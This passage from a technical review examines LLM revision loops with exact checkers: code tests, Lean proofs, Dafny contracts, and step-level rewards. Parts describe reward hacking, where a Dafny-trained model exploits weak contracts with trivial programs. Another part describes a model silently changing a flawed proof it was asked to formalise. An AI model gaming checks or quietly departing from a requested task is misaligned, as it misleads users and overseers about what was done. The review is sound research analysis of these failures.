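The condition with both program and facts also wasn't a full revision loop, because the program in the prompt came from the facts-only condition rather than from the model's own latest repair. For 250 of the 290 pairs, the facts were identical in all four rounds, so the model was probably making four separate repairs to the same program. A loop in which the model revised its own latest repair might do better.

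The cost rule would predict more benefit for nearly correct programs, and a later look at the data seemed to show this. Adding the program and facts beat fresh sampling by 10 pairs where the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, but lost by 8 where it had passed none. In a new run on 69 nearly correct programs, however, it beat fresh sampling by 6 pairs (p = 0.07) and the placebo by only 1. A more detailed message, which included the values the program had returned and any exceptions, also beat the placebo by 1.

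A month later, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a learned controller meant to make better use of the errors by choosing repair instructions according to the kinds of error it had seen. A 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted 40 problems that were hard for it, with four attempts per condition. It solved 10 problems with real error content, 12 when a placebo replaced that content, 8 with errors taken from another problem, and 7 with a version of the controller that stopped learning during the run.

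In the same study, İşcan also tried putting the error information into the model's weights by training a small add-on, called an adapter, on 1,964 examples that each matched a task and a failing program with the program's errors. The model solved 8 problems both with and without this adapter, and 10 with an adapter trained on the same errors shuffled among the tasks.

These negative results are weak evidence. Each planned comparison depended on at most eight problems that only one condition solved, and with eight such problems, one condition has to solve seven of them to reach p < 0.05. The study also used only public tests, because İşcan had planned to run the hidden ones only after a positive result. It doesn't confirm that error content helps small models, but it can't rule that out.

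### A prover trained on Lean's messages

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a Lean prover, both to write complete proofs and to correct failed ones. During reinforcement learning, half of the inputs were theorems to prove from scratch, and half were failed proofs with Lean's feedback.

Lin and colleagues then let the 32-billion-parameter model revise each proof up to five times. In one version of the experiment, they removed the error messages but still showed the model its failed proofs and earlier reasoning, and allowed the same number of revisions. They report that its score on miniF2F fell significantly. Removing the earlier reasoning but keeping the messages lowered the score much less.

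This is good evidence that the trained model uses the messages. However, the model had learned to revise from prompts that contained messages, so part of the drop could be due to the unfamiliarity of prompts without them. The Baldur experiment with Isabelle avoids this problem because First and colleagues trained a separate repair model without messages, and that model lost the advantage over fresh sampling.

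In the main result, the model proved 92.7% of miniF2F at pass@32 with up to five revisions, and 92.2% at pass@8192 without revision. But pass@32 here means 32 runs of up to six proofs each, or up to 192 proofs in total. The table counts every proof.

| Method | Most proofs per theorem | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| 32 fresh attempts | 32 | 88.1% |
| 32 runs with up to two revisions | 96 | 90.4% |
| 128 fresh attempts | 128 | 90.5% |
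| 32 runs with up to five revisions | 192 | 92.7% |
| 256 fresh attempts | 256 | 91.0% |
| 8,192 fresh attempts | 8,192 | 92.2% |

So the real comparison is between 192 proofs and 8,192, which is still about 43 times fewer. The half-point lead is about one theorem out of 244. Fresh sampling had almost stopped improving by 8,192 attempts, so comparing against that number makes revision look more efficient. Five revisions gain about four theorems over 256 fresh attempts. Two revisions gain little or nothing over a similar number of fresh attempts.

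Revision compares well here when tokens are counted, unlike in many of the code experiments. A fresh attempt could use up to 30,000 tokens, and a run with two revisions could use up to 40,000. The combined token limit for 32 such runs therefore equals that of about 43 fresh attempts, and the runs scored higher than 64 fresh attempts.

### APRIL: learning from deliberately broken proofs

OProver learned to repair proofs from its own failed attempts. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) instead broke 39,492 correct proofs in four ways and kept the versions that Lean rejected. The resulting dataset, APRIL, has 260,125 broken proofs, each with Lean's error message, the proof state at the error, the original proof as the correction, and an explanation written by a language model.

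After training on APRIL, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters repaired 27.4% of the test proofs in a single attempt, up from 1.1% before. The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 repaired 26.8% on the same test, though it was designed for repeated attempts. Training only on repair, without the explanations, raised the smaller model's score to 31.2%.

The breakdown by type of error is less encouraging. These are the repair rates for the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2.

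| How the team broke the proof | Share of APRIL | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped a theorem for a similar one | 59.5% | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Swapped tactics for similar ones | 23.9% | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Had a language model rewrite one line | 7.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Had a language model rewrite the end of the proof | 9.5% | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The last two kinds are closest to the errors that models make, and training hardly changed the prover's success on them. (The 4-billion-parameter model improved on both, from almost nothing to 16.0% and 13.2%.) Much of what the prover learned may therefore be how to undo a particular kind of swap, for example by trying `nlinarith` wherever `linarith` has failed.

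Artificial errors also don't include failures of planning. Every broken proof in APRIL is a small change away from one that works, so the theorem is true and the approach is sound. When a model's own proof fails, the theorem may be false or the approach unsound. Wang and colleagues tried to collect more natural failures by giving one prover's rejected proofs to another for repair, but the second prover usually wrote a new proof instead.

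APRIL also did not test the trained models with Lean's message withheld, so it shows that repair can be taught but not how much the message contributes. One small experiment addresses the question more directly. DeepSeek repaired 4% of failing proofs when it also received explanations from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and 29% when the explanations came from the trained version. The content of an explanation clearly matters, although a good explanation may simply contain the fix.

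### Treating messages as types of failure

The number of possible wrong proofs is practically unlimited, but Lean reports their errors with a fairly small set of messages. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) bases its training method on this observation. In failed miniF2F proofs by Kimina-Prover, another Lean model, three types of message made up 52% of all errors: a failed `linarith`, an unknown name and unsolved goals.

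If $\Phi(c)$ is Lean's message for a failed proof $c$, then the proofs that fail in the same way form the set

$$\Psi(c) = \{\, c' : \Phi(c') = \Phi(c) \,\}.$$

Li and colleagues hoped that proofs in the same set need similar repairs, so that a model that learns to fix one can use what it learned on a different theorem. To create training examples, they matched a prover's failed proofs with its successful proofs of the same theorems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning that led from each failed proof to the successful one. They then used expert iteration, in which the model attempts new problems and trains on its own successful revisions. The model receives only its last failed proof and Lean's messages about it.

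In one example, the model used Lean's error message to replace a flawed proof plan. The task was to prove that 12 divides $4^{n+1} + 20$ for every natural number $n$. The failed proof used induction on $n+1$ to show that $4^{n+1}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. That induction starts from exponent 0, but $4^0 = 1$ leaves a remainder of 1. Lean's message showed that the base case had reduced to proving `False`. The model identified this as a problem and switched to induction on $n$ for the whole expression. The new base case was $4 + 20 = 24$, and Lean accepted the proof.

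How the prompt presents an error message can matter as much as whether it includes one. Li and colleagues gave a smaller version of Kimina-Prover two fresh attempts at each of 477 miniF2F theorems, and it solved 277. They then trained one version of this model with Lean's messages inserted at the lines where the errors occurred, and another with the messages at the end of the proof. After two passes through the training data, the first version solved 284 theorems with one attempt and one revision. The second solved 246, fewer than the original model solved without messages. But the position of a message also gives the model information about where the proof failed, so the difference between the two versions isn't purely one of format.

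The gain of seven theorems over fresh sampling is small, but the method gained much more on harder problems. With 64 attempts per theorem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 32 PutnamBench problems by fresh sampling and 46 when it could also revise. The first round of training added one problem and expert iteration added another 16, for a total of 63. When trained only on its finished proofs, the prover solved 28, so extra training data can't explain the improvement. On miniF2F, the fully trained version with revision scored the same as the original without revision.

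The error types are also coarse. A failed `linarith` can mean that the claim is false, or that it is true but the proof hasn't supplied a needed fact. On the hardest miniF2F theorems, the trained version of Goedel-Prover-V2 fixed fewer than one in a thousand of these failures, although they were the most common error in its training data.

### When the message lacks the missing information

Some failures occur because the model lacks information about the surrounding code. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied code that raises exceptions, which signal that something has gone wrong in a program. They removed such code from 304 Java methods and asked models to restore it, with the developers' tests as the specification. In one case, a fax service had to raise a `FaxException` if a program tried to initialise it twice.

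The ExCoder system adds information from the rest of the project to the prompt. It lists the methods and variables the model can use and shows how to construct the required exception. It also runs the tests and reports facts such as which lines they reached. The table shows pass@5 on the developers' tests for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

| Prompt | No repair | Up to four repairs |
|---|---|---|
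| Method and tests | 73.4% | 84.5% |
| Method, tests and ExCoder's context | 86.2% | 96.2% |

Fresh sampling without the added context did not help, as pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 were all 73.4%. The 11-point gain from repair must have come from the context added after failure, but the study can't separate the effect of the failed code from that of the error messages.

Most successful repairs came in the first round, and after four rounds the model still did slightly worse than with the extra context and no repair. A failed test can show that the method raised no exception, but it doesn't list the variables that would reveal the problem. Extra context and repair seem to fix mostly different failures, since using both gained almost as much as the separate gains added together.

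Zhong and colleagues also added each kind of context separately. The list of available methods and variables raised pass@5 to 82.1%, and the exception constructors raised it to 78.5%. The facts from running the tests barely changed pass@5. The model could copy a name or a constructor into its code, but it had to work out what a list of executed lines implied. Lean provers also have trouble with unknown lemma names.

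### Model size, training or task?

The evidence is strongest for training, because several studies changed the training while keeping the model size and task fixed. APRIL raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 1.1% to 27.4%, and expert iteration raised Goedel-Prover-V2's PutnamBench total while training on finished proofs did not. RLEF provides similar evidence for code. When it gave trained models feedback from an unrelated problem, they made fewer repairs, which suggests that they were relying at least partly on the content of the feedback.

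Models don't need special training to benefit from detailed feedback, though. In the Self-Debugging experiments, GPT-4 had no training for the loop, but it did much better on the translation task when given test results than when told only whether its code was correct. Model size may be part of the explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of training, because large general-purpose models have probably already seen a great deal of debugging. The APRIL test gives a cleaner comparison within one family. Without APRIL training, the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 repaired 26.8% of proofs, and the 8-billion-parameter version repaired 15.5%.

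How much the error message helps also depends on the task. On MBPP, the same kind of test results raised GPT-4's score by less than two points over a bare verdict, compared with almost eight on translation. An exact description of a failure may also not help if the model can't solve the problem. İşcan's problems were especially hard, because the models had failed all of them eight times, and more than half of the time their best program had passed no public test.

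The most likely explanation is that a model's size and training determine whether it can use an error message, while the task determines how much useful information the message contains. Lean can detect without error that a goal is unproved, but exact checking can't replace the learned judgment needed to decide what to do about it. In a loop without a PRM, that judgment has to come from the proving model. A direct test would repeat İşcan's conditions, including messages taken from the wrong proof, with a large model or a trained prover. None of these studies has done that for Lean.

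## What can still be wrong with an answer that passes?

An answer that passes can still be wrong, usually because the specification is faulty. The tests may miss a bug or contain a wrong expected result, or a formal statement may mean something other than its author intended. The revision loop doesn't correct these errors, because the model gets an error message and another attempt only when the checker rejects an answer. Revision and training make faults in the specification matter more, because both push the model toward answers that pass, whether or not they are correct.

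### Bugs that the tests miss

The repaired median function passes both of its tests, but it crashes on an empty list, which neither test covers. Adding tests makes it less likely that a bug is missed. If a bug affects a share $q$ of all inputs, the chance that $n$ tests on random inputs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. For a bug that affects 1% of inputs, ten tests miss it 90% of the time, and 800 tests miss it about 0.03% of the time. But 800 tests almost always miss a bug that affects one input in a million. And random tests never catch the median function's crash if the script that generates them never produces an empty list.

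EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Liu, Xia and colleagues, added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, taking the expected outputs from reference solutions. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as the original and MBPP+ has 35 times as many. A program that passes the original tests but fails an added one is wrong, assuming the added test is right. The table shows how the added tests change the first-attempt scores of four models from 2024.

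| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 87.8% | 91.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 81.7% | 84.7% | 70.6% |

About 5% of the GPT-4o programs that passed HumanEval failed the added tests. On MBPP, which originally had only three tests per problem, the figure was 16%, or 57 programs.

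Competition problems have the same weakness. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program has to find the smallest light radius that lets a set of lanterns light a whole street. A typical wrong program checks the gaps between lanterns and the gap at the far end of the street, but forgets the gap at the start. It passes every public test, but on a street of length 10 with lanterns at positions 8 and 9, it returns 1 when the answer is 8.

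In the SWE-bench experiment by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, the coding agents' faulty patches had usually passed the tests that the agents ran.

### Wrong tests

Many tasks come without a usable test suite, so the model has to write one. Its tests can accept a wrong program, or they can reject a correct one because the expected output is wrong.

In Reflexion, only 1.4% of the HumanEval programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, but the rate was 16.3% on MBPP, where Reflexion lowered the score.

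Chen and colleagues also criticise Reflexion for running the benchmark's hidden tests on a program before repairing it. This would let the system leave correct programs alone, much as the answer key did in the self-correction studies that Huang and colleagues examined. But the criticism is hard to reconcile with the MBPP result, because a loop that repaired only programs that had failed the hidden tests shouldn't have lowered the score, except through chance differences between runs.

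Chen and colleagues measured how well self-written tests work without such help. Each of the four models wrote ten tests per problem and had up to two rounds of repair. The table shows the HumanEval+ scores after the second round. For the last column, the model saw how the program's variables changed on the test inputs, but not the expected outputs or whether the program had passed.

| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details | Own inputs, values during the run |
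|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

The loop improved every model's results when it used the benchmark's tests, but left every model with a worse result than its first attempt when it used the models' own tests.

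On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right. But all ten expected outputs were right for only 59% of the problems, and a single wrong one is enough to reject a correct program. (If the errors had been independent, all ten would have been right for only 34% of the problems, so the errors cluster on certain problems.) GPT-4o's tests rejected 43% of its programs, and about three quarters of the rejected programs were correct.

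More detailed feedback did more harm because it included the wrong expected output, whereas a bare verdict shows only that something failed. A model that relies on the wrong output will rewrite a correct program to produce it, even when the error message is precise and the comparison is exact.

GPT-4o's own tests rejected about 70% of its correct programs on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38% on HumanEval. They were still more useful on LiveCodeBench because more than half of its programs there were wrong, so most rejections were correct. Their verdicts raised its score from 46.0% to 49.1%. None of the other three models gained from their own tests' verdicts after two rounds.

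Showing the model the values during the run avoids the problem of wrong expected outputs, because it needs only test inputs. These were much more reliable, with at least 90% valid for every model. On LiveCodeBench this raised all four scores, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats feedback after execution, but this is slightly overstated, since GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench with pass-or-fail verdicts alone. Without expected outputs, the check is also no longer an exact comparison but a learned judgment, because the model has to decide from the values whether its own program is right.

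### Training a model to write better tests

One remedy is to train a model to write code and tests together. Tang and colleagues describe an earlier system, CURE, that does this with reinforcement learning. CURE writes many programs and tests for a problem, then chooses the program that passes the most tests. A wrong test does less damage here than in a repair loop, because a test that rejects every program doesn't change the ranking.

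However, CURE writes its tests from the problem description alone, so nothing in particular leads it to test the case with both lanterns at the far end of the street, and it picked programs that lacked the check. It also can't repair a program, so better tests don't help if none of its candidates is correct.

FixAudit, Tang and colleagues' own system, trains one model for two roles. The Auditor reads the current program and writes a test to break it, and the Fixer repairs the program. During training, the Auditor's reward for a test with input $x$ and expected output $y$ is

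$$R = \text{Valid}(x,y)\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Reveal}(P,x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{P'} \text{Reveal}(P',x,y)\right].$$

Valid is 1 if a reference solution also returns $y$, and 0 otherwise. Reveal is 1 if a valid test makes a program return something other than $y$. $P$ is the current program, and the $P'$ are other attempted repairs of the same problem. Few tests break any one program, so the sum gives the Auditor more chances to get a reward. Because Valid multiplies everything, the Auditor gets no reward for a test with a wrong expected output, however many programs it breaks.

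The Fixer first trains on failing public tests. It gets a reward only if its repair passes the failing test and breaks none of the tests the program passed before. In a second round, it trains on the Auditor's tests, but its reward depends on hidden tests. The Auditor's test serves only as a hint because its expected output may be wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter model using FixAudit solved 34.7% of problems on average across four benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, without additional training, solved about 25%, and other methods applied to the smaller model solved 23–25%. FixAudit's programs passed 60.3% of the tests on average, so many of them were partly right and could easily have passed a less thorough test suite.

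FixAudit has the reference solution only in training, so on a new problem nothing filters out the Auditor's wrong tests, although the Fixer was trained to allow for such errors.

In the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn that tests written from existing code can preserve its bugs. Suppose a function should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the program sorts the original list instead, a test based on that program can treat the changed list as correct. This can also happen when the test writer sees only a description of the code, if another model generated that description from the buggy program. FixAudit avoids this in training by taking the correct output from a separate reference solution. Tests can also be too strict. For example, when two items tie, a test may accept only one order even though the task allows either.

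### A theorem that answers a different question

A Lean theorem about all inputs leaves no input untested, but it may not be the theorem that people wanted. In September 2026 this became a public dispute over one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

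Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity, and $f$ an external force such as gravity. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its velocity becomes infinite in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that blow-up can occur, both as a paper and in Lean. The proof uses a specially constructed external force. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had instead wanted a starting flow $u_0$ that blows up when the external force $f$ is zero. But the official problem statement, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, includes an option "C" that requires only some pair $(u_0, f)$ that leads to blow-up. Proving blow-up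 without a force would settle option C, but the converse need not hold.

Three mathematicians soon posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears when the force is removed, so the method can't be extended to the unforced problem. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved", though he accepted that the Clay problem itself is settled.

The checker wasn't at fault. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said in an interview in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that community members had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. The loophole was already in the official English statement, so the dispute doesn't depend on a bad translation into Lean either. Letting the solver choose the force can only make the statement easier to prove, so a proof search would tend to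 use the loophole.

In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a solution that needs no external force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as a stronger solution. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a numerical calculation it depends on was still unpublished the day after the announcement.

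### A written proof that Lean never checked

OpenAI's Lean proof accompanies a 166-page paper. Lean has checked the proof but not the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They study autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical language into the language of a proof assistant.

In one example, GPT-6 Astra received an incorrect proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and a request to write it in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, whereas $p(0) = 1$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the proof the user wanted to check is still wrong.

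An ordinary revision loop can easily produce a Lean proof that departs from the written proof it started from. The model translates the written proof into Lean and changes that version until Lean accepts it. Lean checks the final code only against the formal statement, so the model can switch to a different argument whenever one is easier to get accepted, and it has to depart from the original if the written proof contains an error.

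Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the result of reversing a certain derivative, $N$:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

The norm $C^m$ measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order $m$, so the lemma bounds $m$ derivatives of the result using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker. It requires $m+5$ derivatives because its proof estimates an infinite sum less tightly. For another bound, on how pressure affects the flow, the Lean code differs from the paper in both result and method.

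The theorem isn't in doubt, because the Lean proof is complete without the paper's stronger lemma. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. But anyone who wants to use its lemma with $m+4$ derivatives has to rely on the written argument, which needs as much scrutiny as any other. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the problem, since someone would still have to show that the two arguments match.

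Reviewing the paper is slow. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI needed 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

### Certifying the statement as well as the proof

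The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$, apart from the "trivial" zeros $-2, -4, -6, \dots$. It is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

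No one can read a proof of that length, so the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it by machine and certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which covers "both the statement and the proof". The checks addressed several separate ways a formal proof can mislead.

| Possible fault | Check |
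|---|---|
| The theorem isn't the real Riemann hypothesis | Two independent tools compared it with the definition already in Mathlib |
| The proof assumes something unproved | The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |
| The source code interferes with the checking | Checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that can't execute code |

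The comparison with Mathlib matters most for establishing what was proved. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains, it showed that the proof had not replaced the hypothesis with an easier statement. Mathlib's definition existed before the proof, and nobody had shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument.

Independent checkers reduce the risk from bugs in Lean itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. When *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, appeared on 22 November, the official kernel was still rechecking the complete exported file, but every finished check had accepted the proof.

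This case also avoids the mismatch between a Lean proof and a paper, since no paper is presented as the same argument. But people know the hypothesis is true without yet understanding why. unwire.hk reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft explanation to help colleagues follow the methods.

Lean verified both theorems, and the two cases differ mainly in how the problems were stated. Everyone agreed in advance on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and Mathlib contained that statement. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, however, was broader than the question most experts were asking.

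### Searching for whatever passes

A weak check becomes less reliable the longer a system searches. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability $e$. If the attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first pass, the chance that it ends with a wrong answer within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{e}{p+e}\left(1-(1-p-e)^n\right).$$

Suppose each independent attempt has a chance $p$ of being right and a chance $e = 2\%$ of being wrong but passing the check, and the loop stops at the first pass. On an easy problem with $p = 50\%$, the chance that the loop returns a wrong answer stays below 4%, however many attempts are allowed. On a hard problem with $p = 1\%$, that chance is 2% after one attempt and 63% after a hundred, because wrong answers that pass are twice as common as right ones.

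A program can also pass tests that the model wrote itself and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that, among GPT-4o's programs that passed its own tests, about 4% were wrong on HumanEval and about 14% on the harder LiveCodeBench.

Training makes this worse because it changes $e$. If wrong answers that pass earn a reward, the model learns to produce more of them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Dafny programs. Each Dafny program has a contract that states what must be true of its input and output, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract on every input.

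The reward was 1 for a program that the verifier accepted, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. A program also got 0 if it changed its contract or switched off verification. On 265 tasks that the model hadn't trained on, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. At that peak, the verifier must have accepted at least 53% of the programs, even if all the others earned 0.1.

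Tan then read the model's programs for five of these tasks and found many of them very short. In one task, the contract required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number passed. In another, the contract contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program just called it. The verifier worked correctly in both cases.

The program that returns a constant answer is useless to anyone who wanted the task done, but the one that calls the helper returns the right result, so a user might be happy with it. It is a failure only as training, because the model gets a full reward without learning to write the algorithm.

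Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from weak contracts, but Tan's next step gives a rough idea of how common such contracts are. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a benchmark for verified programming on how well its contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 met Tan's standards, including 196 of the 677 drawn from APPS, the source of the original training tasks. Some of the rest failed only because they were too easy, but benchmarks with machine-checked contracts appear to need auditing as much as those with unit tests.

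On the filtered tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filtered set also included tasks from other sources, and the model had to answer in a different format, so the lower peak doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward was false. In a later run on the filtered tasks, the model could read the verifier's messages and try up to four times. The share of tasks it solved with a verified program rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

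### Defences

Hidden tests, like the private ones in RLEF, prevent a model from fitting its program to the examples it can see. But they cover only a sample of inputs, and they have to stay out of the revision loop. If a system uses them to decide whether to keep revising, as critics of Reflexion say it did, a good score no longer shows that the system can recognise a correct program.

Locking the specification stops a model from proving an easier statement than the one it was given. Tan's reward function compared each contract with the original, and the Lean community's tools did the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Some agents also use a learned reviewer, and AxProverBase uses one to review proofs that compile. But locking can't fix a specification that was weak from the start. The constant program in Tan's study passed the comparison because the model had not changed the contract.

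Running several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them, but they all check the same statement. Independent checkers' acceptance of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof didn't establish whether the external force belonged in the problem.

The specification still needs review, and no exact checker can do that, because what people meant isn't written down in a form that a program can compare. Reviewers can read a one-line statement carefully, but they also have to trust the definitions behind it, and stating a theorem formally can be a large job. Tan recalls that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result by Peter Scholze, expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean. Reviewing the contracts for thousands of training tasks by hand is hardly practical, so Tan used a language model and accepted that its ratings might be wrong.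 Even careful human review has limits. Mathematicians had 26 years to read Fefferman's problem statement, but it still included option C when OpenAI's model solved that option.

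## Can exact checks reward each step during training?

Lean checks every tactic in a proof, but most training methods use only the result for the whole proof. OProver rewards a round only if Lean accepts the complete proof, and RLEF rewards a program only if it passes all its tests. When a 40-tactic proof fails at the last tactic, the failure also counts against the 39 valid ones. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that outcome rewards fail to credit correct steps in partly successful solutions, while scores from learned process reward models (PRMs) are often noisy. Rewarding each tactic that Lean accepts might avoid both problems.

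### One verdict for every token

Many provers and code models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and the checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Every token in that answer then gets the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

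Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four proofs and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the correct proof gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in the three failed proofs gets about −0.58, including tokens in valid tactics.

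Much of this unfairness averages out over many groups, because useful tactics appear more often in successful proofs than in failed ones. Step rewards are worth adding only if they separate good tactics from bad ones faster or more reliably than this averaging does.

### Turning Lean's error log into rewards

Kim and Yun add a score for each tactic to the GRPO advantage. Their method splits a proof into tactics and sorts them by position, which is the order in which the model wrote them. It then looks for each tactic in Lean's error log. If $T_j$ is the first tactic with an error, tactic $T_k$ gets the score

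$$\varphi(T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof} \\ d_1 = -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ d_2 = -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j. \end{cases}$$

If a proof fails only because goals remain open, every tactic gets $d_1$.

The last case is a rule called first-error propagation, under which every tactic after the first error also counts as broken. Kim and Yun argue that the model wrote those later tactics to continue an invalid beginning. The rule is sometimes too harsh. In the earlier proof of "q and p", `constructor` creates two separate goals, and a mistake in the first doesn't affect the proof of the second.

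The method then subtracts the group's success rate $\bar g$ from each score, so that failures cost more on easy theorems. It adds the result to the outcome advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the first token of } T_{i,k}]\,\bigl(\varphi(T_{i,k}) - \bar g\bigr).$$

Here $T_{i,k}$ is the tactic in proof $i$ that contains token $t$. A tactic's first token is usually part of its name, such as `apply` or `nlinarith`, so it commits the model to a kind of step.

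Suppose again that one of four proofs is correct, so $\bar g = 0.25$, and that one of the failed proofs has five tactics and first fails at the third.

| Tokens in the failed proof | Outcome term | Step term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of tactics 1 and 2 | −0.58 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of tactics 3, 4 and 5 | −0.58 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.93 |
| All other tokens | −0.58 | None | −0.58 |

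A valid step in a failed proof gets a positive step term only if $d_1$ is larger than the group's success rate. Here $d_1$ is negative, so the term is never positive. The method penalises the first token of a valid tactic more than plain GRPO does (−0.88 against −0.58), and this penalty is only 0.05 smaller than the one for a broken tactic. In the correct proof, the first token of every tactic gets an extra 0.75, whether or not the proof needed that tactic.

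The step terms are also small in total. If each of the five tactics is 20 tokens long, the outcome terms in the failed proof add up to about −57.7 and the step terms to −1.65.

Kim and Yun motivate the scores with an idealised value, the probability that a partial proof will end up valid. This value rises with each valid tactic, because fewer chances remain to make a mistake, and falls to zero at the first error. A reward that followed it exactly would be positive for valid steps. The actual scores keep only its order, with successful proofs at the top and tactics after an error at the bottom. Kim and Yun don't claim that training on these scores is guaranteed to find the best policy. Raising $d_1$ until valid steps earned a positive reward could let a model collect rewards for steps that are valid but useless.

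### What the tactic scores added

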